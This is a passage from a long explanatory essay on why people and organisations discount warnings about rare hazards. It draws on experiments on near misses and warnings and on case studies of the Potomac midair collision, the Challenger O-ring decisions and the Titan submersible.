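The fourth experiment complicates this explanation. Sixty participants only watched outcomes for the first fifty rounds before they began choosing. The early warning had no significant advantage, and even the early group took the risk 77 per cent of the time once it began choosing. An early warning seems to work only if people start making decisions with it in mind. Telling schoolchildren about a danger they'll meet at thirty may therefore achieve little, although sixty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

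The risky button paid about 1.5 cents more per press on average, even allowing for the $15 loss, so people who ignored the warning were making a decent bet. Barron and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which people knew all the odds and payments in advance. Only 28 per cent chose the risky button when they had to commit to one option for a hundred rounds, and participants who could divide the rounds gave it 24 per cent of them. The researchers conclude that an early warning moves people towards what they would prefer with full information. But full information here means a written description, and people tend to give rare events too much weight when the odds are described to them, so it isn't clear whether the people who ignored the warning or those who heeded it were making the mistake.

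### Cough medicine

Records of drug use show a similar pattern. Cisapride, a stomach drug, had about five million American users by 1995. That year, regulators ordered their strongest type of warning for its label after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths. Barron and colleagues cite figures showing that use then fell by 17 per cent among first-time users but rose by 2 per cent among repeat users. The repeat users may have needed the drug more, or had reason to think they tolerated it well, so continuing could have been sensible for them.

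A survey of parents gives slightly better evidence of the cause. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against giving over-the-counter cough and cold medicines to children under two, because of rare but potentially life-threatening side effects. In *To give or not to give*, Miron-Shatz, Barron and colleagues (2010) surveyed 218 American parents who had young children and had heard of the advice. Of those with no older children, 53.3 per cent intended to stop using the medicines, compared with 28.4 per cent of those who also had older children. The two groups reported similar levels of trust in the FDA, amounts of information and rates of side effects.

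The survey is limited because it recorded intentions rather than behaviour, recruited parents through online advertisements, and used having an older child as a rough sign that parents had used the medicine safely. When one analysis allowed the effect of experience to vary with how often the child had been ill, experience no longer predicted parents' intentions. More information seemed to help the experienced parents. Of those who had heard a lot about the advice, 39.5 per cent intended to follow it, compared with 15.4 per cent of those who had heard less. How much new parents had heard made no clear difference. Parents who already meant to comply may have read more, but the result is some reason to repeat a warning to people who have used a product for years.

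People who feel familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. How familiar people feel is only loosely related to how much they have used the product, so some are relying on experience they don't really have.

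The evidence from drugs and parents is useful because the laboratory stakes are so small. Hertwig and colleagues paid two cents a point, and the worst outcome in the warning experiments was losing $15. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but they were comparing small payments with no payment, so we can't infer what people do when they could lose their lives. The participants were also mostly students choosing for themselves, whereas a minister or factory owner often decides about risks to others, though the arithmetic of small samples applies to anyone who learns from a limited record. The later a warning comes, the less it seems to change behaviour. This probably holds for consumers too, but we can't use the 27-point difference in the second experiment to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere.

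### Does news of other people's disasters help?

If one person's experience is too small a sample, telling people what has happened to everyone else might help. Ben Newell and his colleagues tested this in a computer game about where to live. As Newell explained in an article republished by UNSW (2015), participants chose one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. One village was safe but paid less. The other two paid more but had occasional disasters. Disasters were fairly frequent but hit few houses in one, and were very rare but hit most houses in the other, so the risk to any single house was the same in both. All participants knew the risks from the start.

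Some participants learned of a disaster only if it hit their own house. Others also heard about disasters elsewhere in their village, and a third group heard about disasters in every village. The third group had the most information and took the most risks. Newell attributes this to the news from all the villages, which reminded people, round after round, that nothing bad was happening in most places. In earlier field studies, information about how common a rare hazard is had seemed to increase risk-taking. This prompted Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) to study a similar effect with repeated summaries of past outcomes in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*.

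This result, which would be a serious problem for anyone who publishes accident statistics, has not held up well. The original paper, in *Nature Climate Change*, rested on two experiments with 60 participants each. Newell and his colleagues later repeated the comparison between news from one village and news from all of them, with 242 participants and a plan registered in advance. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) report that the predicted increase in risk-taking did not appear. The larger test deserves more weight, so the claim that disaster news makes people reckless is unproven, though there is also little sign that the news made them careful.

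Liang and colleagues then combined seven experiments with the game, covering 841 participants and 1,611 disasters. When a disaster hit a participant's own house, the rate of moving rose at least three times as much as when it hit only the neighbours. A disaster in another village hardly affected the rate. The odds stayed the same in all these cases and were shown on the screen throughout.

In half of the rounds, the safe village paid about 10 points a round on average, compared with 7.5 for the risky villages. The risky villages were then a bad choice for anyone trying to earn points, unlike the risky button in the warning experiments. Participants still chose them 48 per cent of the time. About a third of participants lived through three or more disasters in the game, and they tended to drift back to the risky villages soon after each one. But the game was worth only about $2.50, and some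 players may have enjoyed guessing when the next disaster would come. Real disasters can have longer-lasting effects. *Disaster experience and resident risk preference*, which uses a survey of Chinese households, found that people who had lived through natural or man-made disasters were more averse to risk, although a survey cannot show how they would have felt without the disaster.

### Learning fear from words and from watching

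People can learn to fear something by seeing another person suffer from it, or just by hearing that it is dangerous. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps reviewed the evidence for this in *Social learning of fear* (2007). It goes against the strong version of the hot stove comparison, that people have to be hurt before they become afraid.

In an experiment that Olsson and Phelps published in 2004, participants looked at pictures of faces, and some received a mild electric shock with one of the faces. Others watched somebody else receive the shocks, and a third group only heard from the experimenter that the face would bring a shock. All three groups sweated more when they saw that face. When the pictures flashed by too quickly to notice consciously, the people who had felt or watched the shocks still reacted, but those who had only heard about them did not.

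Watching someone suffer therefore seems to teach fear in a way closer to direct experience than words do. This fits the way one named victim can move people when a table of deaths has not, as Alice Jefferson's story did in the television documentary about asbestos. Words were enough to frighten people in the laboratory, but the conditions were about as favourable as they can be. The participants had no history of safe encounters with the face, expected the shock within minutes, and had good reason to believe the person who controlled the electrodes. None of these conditions holds for someone who hears that a familiar insulating board may kill them in 2040. Sweating at the threat of a shock is also a much smaller response than giving up a profitable product.

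People also seem to rely too much on their own trials when they could learn from others. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, notes that participants in controlled experiments consistently copy others less than would benefit them most. As the title indicates, this is probably not because they think using other people's information is riskier. These experiments concern choices made for profit, such as which crop to plant, but people may well be quicker to copy a neighbour's fear.

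### Optimism and unwelcome news

A person can accept a warning in general and still think it applies mainly to others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Since a whole class cannot be safer than its own average, Weinstein took this as evidence of bias, and many later studies have found the same pattern.

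In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that people's answers to questionnaires about their own risk can look too optimistic even when nobody is biased. Suppose that five people in a hundred will get a disease and everybody knows who they are. The other 95 are right to call their risk below average. The five have a risk far above average, but a scale with only a few steps doesn't let them record how far, so their answers can't offset the other 95. This criticism is strongest for rare harms, which warnings about technology tend to concern. Optimism may still play a part, but averages from these questionnaires are poor evidence of how much.

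Other people avoid finding out. In *The ostrich effect* (2009), Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found that investors looked at their accounts less often when the stock market had fallen, and later work on American retirement accounts found the same. However, a 2014 study by Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues found that British investors checked more often after both daily rises and daily falls. Looking away can be harmless for a long-term investor who doesn't intend to sell. It is much harder to defend in a factory owner who leaves a report on dust unread, because the owner could still install a fan.

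## Why do near misses reassure people?

People who have come close to a disaster often take fewer precautions afterwards than people who have not. This is surprising, because in a near miss something visibly goes wrong without anyone being hurt, so people should be able to learn more from it than from an ordinary safe day.

Near misses reassure people partly because the same event supports opposite conclusions. Suppose a tank in a chemical plant overheats and a valve opens just in time to prevent an explosion. One engineer thinks the tank almost exploded, while a colleague thinks the safety system held. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon calls the first reading a vulnerable near miss and the second a resilient one. Both engineers have a point, because the tank overheated and the valve worked.

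People can disagree in this way for decades. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania badly damaged the plant but released very little radiation and killed nobody. The public saw a serious accident, while the nuclear industry saw a false alarm that showed how safe its technology was. Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant who worked on the accident, suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss.

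### The lucky manager

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both the students and the NASA group rated the manager who had a near miss about the same as the one who succeeded, and significantly differently from the one who failed. Since only chance separates a near miss from a failure, the raters were partly grading the manager's luck. An organisation that promotes people on such ratings will promote some who take bad risks that haven't yet caused a failure.

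Dillon and Tinsley then had people make the risky decision themselves. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only some participants read a final paragraph about near misses. In another, students earned payoffs for running daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

People made riskier choices after near misses because the situation felt less dangerous to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Two people can therefore quote the same odds and still act differently, because one of them remembers getting away with it. Repeating the odds to that person may achieve little. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021), which reports four further studies, attributes the risky choices to base-rate neglect,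 in which people give too much weight to the one case that turned out fine and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

Expertise in risk does not seem to prevent this. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate for the next one.

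### What turns one reading into the other

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied people with varying amounts of real expertise in household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. The effect was weaker when people saw the near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

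When an account of a near miss highlights the damage the event could have caused, Dillon explains, people associate it with vulnerability and become more willing to protect themselves than those who hear only that all was well. But Sandman points out that people given such an account are only about as likely to take precautions as people told about no near miss at all. Highlighting the possible damage seems to cancel the reassurance without adding much caution.

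Leaders may also influence how an organisation interprets a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies recorded during unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised near misses more readily when its leaders stressed safety and the project's significance. The data come from real missions, but the finding is a correlation, and leaders may have talked more about safety when people were already worried.

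The evidence that near misses reassure people is more mixed than Sandman suggests when he calls it "unequivocal". In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which spared the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran, as Dillon herself reports. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) describes an experiment in which near-losses changed supply and demand when people had to guess how others would behave, but did not change how individuals valued the insurance.

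Cheating is the clearest exception. In two experiments with 2,049 participants, reported in *Near-Miss Deterrence*, cheaters who narrowly escaped punishment cut their cheating about as much as those who were punished. This probably fits the distinction between the two readings, since someone who almost gets caught cheating can hardly conclude that the system protected him. A household that a hurricane misses can more easily interpret the miss either way.

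After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, officials warned of aftershocks. Residents whose homes had suffered little damage tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks, according to research cited in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*. They had some evidence for this, since a house that survives one earthquake may well be stronger than average, but the earthquake may also have weakened the house by cracking its foundation.

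### What survival proves

In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, the participants had failure data, so they learned little from a lucky escape. People using a new technology usually lack such data, so for them a period without harm is evidence of safety. Sandman uses this to explain why safety professionals and workers misunderstand each other. Suppose a safety officer knows that a plant has one accident for every 200 near misses. If near misses rise from 200 to 400 a year, the officer should expect two accidents a year instead of one. A worker who doesn't know the ratio, and has seen hundreds of near misses without an accident, can reasonably conclude that near misses seldom lead to accidents, and so be reassured by the same count that alarms the officer.

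A worker can overestimate how much a record of harmless runs proves. Suppose a machine's risk of a serious accident is equally likely, at first, to be 1 in 1,000 per run or 1 in 20. The safer machine gets through n runs without harm with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the dangerous one with probability 0.95ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the machine is the dangerous one after n harmless runs is 0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ). Ten harmless runs lower this chance only from 50 per cent to 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.990), or about 38 per cent.

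A second method needs no starting odds. It finds the highest risk per run, p, at which an unbroken record of n runs would still occur at least 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives this value, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper limit.

| Harmless runs in a row | Chance that the risk is 1 in 20, from equal odds | Highest risk per run still compatible with the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
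| 10 | 38% | 26% |
| 24 | 23% | 12% |
| 50 | 7% | 6% |
| 100 | under 1% | 3% |

The space shuttle flew 24 missions before the loss of Challenger in 1986. A record of 24 harmless runs is still compatible with a risk of about 12 per cent per run, or close to one disaster in every eight. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Even a hundred harmless runs can't rule out a risk of 3 per cent, which would be too high for an airliner.

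These figures assume that all the runs are alike and that one does not affect the next. Fifty runs in mild weather are poor evidence about a storm, and a machine that wears out may be getting more dangerous as its record improves. Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to the opposite mistake of believing that a string of near misses makes an accident "overdue". If the risk is constant, the next run is as dangerous as the last.

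So far the calculation counts only whether each run ended in harm. A near miss provides more information, because people can inspect what went wrong. Suppose the safer machine shows visible damage after 1 in 100 of its harmless runs, and the dangerous one after 1 in 5. These numbers are invented, but a more dangerous machine will usually show damage more often.

| What people know about ten harmless runs | Chance that the risk is 1 in 20 |
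| --- | --- |
| Nobody checked for damage | 38% |
| Inspectors checked each time and found none | 7% |
| Inspectors found damage after one run | 64% |
| Inspectors found damage after two runs | 98% |

Nobody was hurt in any of the cases in the table, yet the chance that the machine is dangerous ranges from 7 to 98 per cent. A manager who records each run only as a success estimates that chance at 38 per cent every time, which is too high if the machine came back clean and much too low if it came back damaged. Visible damage during a harmless run should therefore raise the estimate of the risk, but people who are reassured by the safe ending lower it. Inspection is worth paying for even when it finds nothing, because ten inspected runs without damage justify much more confidence that the machine is safe than ten runs that nobody inspected.

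### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines have better records of near misses than most industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, defines an incident as an occurrence other than an accident that "affected or could have affected" safe operation. This definition is broad enough to include many events in which nobody was in much danger.

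*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied whether American commercial airlines became safer after near misses. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and those of other airlines, which supports the earlier point that much of a society's learning is second-hand. They learned from near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines took fire on board and ice on the wings seriously because both had caused accidents before. They paid less attention when an aircraft rolled on the runway when it should have been stationary, because this had not yet caused an accident.

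Airlines seem to have needed a past disaster, though not a new one each time, to recognize which near misses mattered. When a hazard has never killed anyone, its near misses look like minor irregularities. Airlines have to rank thousands of reports, and past accidents are a sensible guide for that, but a poor one for new equipment and new ways of flying. The researchers suggest paying special attention to events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often.

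Peter Madsen, the lead researcher, also said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If so, other industries probably learn even less from theirs.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit it over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

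The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarised the conclusions of its investigation a year later in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs the airspace and runs air traffic control, had placed a helicopter route directly beneath an approach path for airliners, with no procedure to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Some helicopter operators wrongly thought the altitudes printed for the route provided separation. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes that crossed their approach.

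Aircraft stayed apart mostly because pilots looked out of the window. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew said they could see it and asked to stay clear of it by eye, which controllers call visual separation, and the controller agreed. He was handling both helicopters and airliners that night, and the number of aircraft on his frequency rose to twelve. About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic alert had sounded, he asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The crew missed that instruction because somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. They again said they could see the jet.

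In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' explanation of the controller's behaviour, which resembles the experimental findings on reassurance. Controllers came to rely on visual separation because it had "repeatedly worked as expected", and a busy controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. Each crossing without a collision strengthened the expectation that it would work, even when the aircraft had come uncomfortably close.

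The FAA held safety data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but it did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. It also did not act on recommendations from local air traffic control staff and other helicopter operators, who had raised concerns about known conflict areas. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in safety reporting, so its safety staff did not realise that crews routinely flew above the route's permitted altitude or came dangerously close to other aircraft.

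Reassurance explains some of these failures better than others. It fits the controller well, but the Army's safety staff could hardly have been reassured by close calls they didn't know about. At the FAA, the board found missing analysis and neglected recommendations, but those findings don't show whether officials looked at the close encounters and concluded that the system was working. The airline study doesn't fit neatly either, because a midair collision is one of the most obvious dangers in aviation.

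On January 27, 2026, the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the DCA midair collision, including 33 recommendations for the FAA and eight for the Army. According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*, the board found that the main cause was placing the helicopter route so close to a runway approach without procedures to reduce the danger, combined with several organisations' failure to identify and address known risks.

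Like the worried memos found in accident inquiries, the close encounters near Washington mean little until someone compares them with those at other busy airports. But before anyone knew where a collision would happen, local controllers and helicopter operators had pointed to particular places where aircraft came into conflict.

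## Why do organisations that know of a hazard carry on?

The person who notices a hazard in an organisation can seldom stop the work. An engineer who finds a damaged part tells a supervisor, who summarises the problem for a manager, who has to fit it into a briefing with many others. Even if all three are honest, they may lose the detail that worried the engineer. A manager who halts the work immediately faces delay, expense and an annoyed customer. If the hazard was real, halting also prevents the accident that would have proved the manager right, so colleagues may remember only the delay.

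### Signs that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed one of the first general theories of how organisations miss warnings, most fully in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He worked from official inquiries into accidents, including the 1966 collapse of a coal tip onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales, which killed 116 children and 28 adults. Turner argued that such a disaster begins years earlier, when conditions start to differ from what people in the organisation believe about its hazards. During this "incubation period", signs of danger accumulate, but people misread them, or several people each have part of the information and nobody combines it. In his account, people revise their beliefs only when an accident such as a collapse or fire occurs.

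Turner also described habits that keep staff from recognising warning signs. They dismiss outsiders' complaints as ill-informed, or work hard on one problem and overlook a worse one. At Aberfan, complaints focused on the fine, wet waste in the tip, which drew attention away from the instability of the whole tip.

The collision near Reagan National Airport fits Turner's description rather well, because the FAA held data that it had not properly analysed and the Army's safety staff did not know how high their crews flew. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger fits it less well. Some of the knowledge was scattered there too, but the people in charge of the boosters knew about the damaged seals and discussed them repeatedly.

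### Challenger's seals

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to seals that had failed in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket and let hot gas escape.

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. The second was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded both from the burning fuel. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, and Thiokol's analysis indicated that pressure at ignition would tighten the joint.

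In 1977 a test with pressurised water showed that the joint opened instead. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979, more than two years before the first shuttle flight. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", both of which later happened at this joint on Challenger. The commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

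After flights began, the boosters came back with damage that the design did not allow for, and each time NASA and Thiokol found a reason to continue.

| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Marshall reclassified the joint as lacking a reliable backup, and NASA waived its rule requiring one |
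| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inch missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot showed that gas had got past primary rings | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inch, and gas also eroded the backup | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

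The margin in the 1984 argument was five thousandths of an inch, or about 5 per cent. A year later, a ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this also cast doubt on the calculations for the other joints. Mulloy replied that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed. He said this one had probably never been able to seal, and that the leak test had missed the fault because putty hid it. Marshall therefore relied on testing at higher pressure.

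That was a reasonable answer to the latest problem, but the leak test blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. When the pressure for testing the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 per cent. At 200 pounds it was 88 per cent. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both told the Rogers Commission that they had known the test could contribute to the damage. They accepted this because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

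By mid-1985 some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until the seals were fixed. When he was later asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

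Senior officials heard about the seals. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion, and concluded that flying was safe if the joints passed their leak tests. In December, Russell recommended closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol, sent the request to NASA, and five days before the launch somebody marked the problem closed. Mulloy called this a mistake, but it kept the launch constraint from coming up at Challenger's flight review.

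### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers had reason to worry about how the rubber rings would behave in the cold. In a laboratory test at 100°F, a squeezed ring stayed in contact with metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In a conference call that evening, Lund recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

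NASA's managers on the call disliked the recommendation. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had shown much worse damage, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the joint had no temperature limit and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He recalled arguing that the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a limit.

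Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, using photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, nobody answered.

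Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. That night, as Lund testified to the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case will lose. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that the engineers could not have proved the seals would fail, since some had held. Under the usual rule, the same charts could have stopped the launch, because they did not show the seals would work at that temperature.

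Better use of the records would have helped the engineers. The managers looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damaged seals, and found none. The commission also included the undamaged flights. Joints between segments showed heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing temperature after an accident can make such a pattern look stronger than it is, but the laboratory tests had already given a physical reason to expect it.

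The officials with the final say did not hear about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it to the next level. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the seals. Mulloy later explained that his own level had resolved the issue and that nobody had broken a launch rule. After the accident, which killed seven people, the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known, and he may well have been right, though he was speaking with hindsight.

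### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her book on the space shuttle disaster. She uses the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standard. Engineers find something that should not happen, analyse it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. They then use that conclusion as the starting point for judging the next surprise. Someone who compares each flight only with the previous one sees a small change, even though the designers had expected no damage.

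Vaughan had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule, but she came to believe they had mostly followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure with signatures and reasons. Schedule and cost still mattered in her account, but as assumptions that engineers and managers shared. She also argued that dividing the work among many offices left each with only a partial view, even when nobody was hiding anything.

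The official investigation, by the Rogers Commission, put more blame on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but neither informed senior officials nor acted promptly. The commission also found that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly believed his managers were under heavy pressure, while Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him.

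Vaughan's account explains the years before January 1986 better than misconduct does. Thiokol's engineers had helped to produce the arguments for flying, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing under normal conditions. Managers briefed headquarters on every case of erosion, which they are unlikely to have done if they were hiding it. But closing an unsolved problem on request looks more like a wish to be rid of it than a sincere change of standard.

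Drift also explains the night before the launch less well. By then the engineers had recognised the danger and recommended waiting, but their managers overruled them within half an hour. Vaughan argues that NASA habitually demanded hard numbers and that the engineers' argument was full of gaps. That explains why Mulloy challenged them, but not why uncertainty about the coldest launch yet should count in favour of launching. Customer pressure is probably part of the explanation, even if nobody made a threat. The dispute affects the remedy. Replacing the managers would help if they were reckless, but if Vaughan is right, honest successors would drift in the same way.

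### Titan

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, the pilot and the chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that operated it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the loss preventable. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends, and no national authority or recognised outside body had registered, certified or inspected the submersible.

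OceanGate had received warnings more than five years earlier. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, lost his job after criticising the project. In February 2018, according to CBS News, he complained to the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that the company had dismissed him for raising concerns about the development and testing of the first Titan hull. OceanGate sued him, accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement. USAfrica (2025) reports that he later withdrew his complaint because of the stress of the litigation. The U.S. Coast Guard criticised OSHA for not investigating in time, and both itself and OSHA for poor coordination. It thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic plans.

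A second warning came from outside the company. The exhibits in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* include a letter to OceanGate, dated 27 March 2018, from the Marine Technology Society, a professional body. In it, experts on crewed submersibles objected to the company's experimental approach and urged it to have an independent body test and certify Titan. OceanGate did not do so, and argued in a 2019 blog post that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation before testing would hold innovation back.

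These warnings concerned Titan's first hull, which OceanGate took out of service in 2019 after it was damaged. The hull that imploded was a replacement. The warnings therefore did not predict the exact failure, but the objection to diving without independent certification applied equally to both hulls. The damage to the first hull also gave the company evidence about its design before anyone died.

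OceanGate relied on sensors that recorded sound from the hull of its submersible, Titan, and measured strain during dives. The very loud noises at the end of dive 80 in 2022 were clear signs that layers of the hull were separating, according to *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (Ladkin, 2025). The strain readings shifted afterwards. NTSB investigators quoted by Good Morning America found that OceanGate had analysed its data wrongly and so did not know that it needed to retire Titan immediately. Titan made seven more dives with a damaged hull before the fatal one, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate's 'Titan' went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*. The Jerusalem Post reports that OceanGate also left Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter and never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert.

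The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate discouraged staff and contractors from voicing safety concerns by firing people or threatening to. When a contractor raised several concerns in 2022, a company director replied that the contractor had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", according to The Nightly's *OceanGate Titan submarine disaster report 2025* (2025).

Regulators had little power over the company. Titan dived in international waters, and OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and used allowances for scientific work. The Coast Guard found that the company deliberately created and exploited confusion about which rules applied, but also that there were no effective rules for new kinds of submersible. gCaptain reports that the NTSB has since recommended making existing international guidance on such vessels mandatory.

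### Drift and defiance

Comparing the path of the warnings in the two cases shows how differently an organisation can fail.

| | Challenger | Titan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who noticed | Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol | A senior employee, outside experts and a contractor |
| Whom they told | Their managers, in memos and reviews | Company leaders and a federal agency |
| What became of the message | "Unacceptable" turned into "not desirable but is acceptable" | Leaders treated it as disloyalty or a bad attitude |
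| Who could stop the work | Managers at several levels, the highest of whom did not hear of the final dispute | In practice, the chief executive |
| What stopping would have cost | A delayed launch and, for Thiokol, an unhappy customer | Income for a company short of money |

Normalisation of deviance describes Titan only in part. NASA drifted from its own demanding standard through meetings and formal sign-offs, whereas OceanGate openly rejected the standard that the rest of its industry used, so it could not drift from it. The concept fits the period after dive 80 better, because OceanGate had relied on its monitoring system for safety and then carried on diving when the readings changed.

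Rush dived in Titan himself, so he presumably believed it would hold. A cold calculation about other people's lives is therefore unlikely, but misconduct is not ruled out. The U.S. Coast Guard found that he had misrepresented Titan as indestructible, and investigators would have recommended a criminal referral had he survived. The same report credits established deep-sea practice with a strong safety record for commercial submersibles. Other operators had mostly done what the experts asked of OceanGate.

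### Why experience teaches organisations so little about disasters

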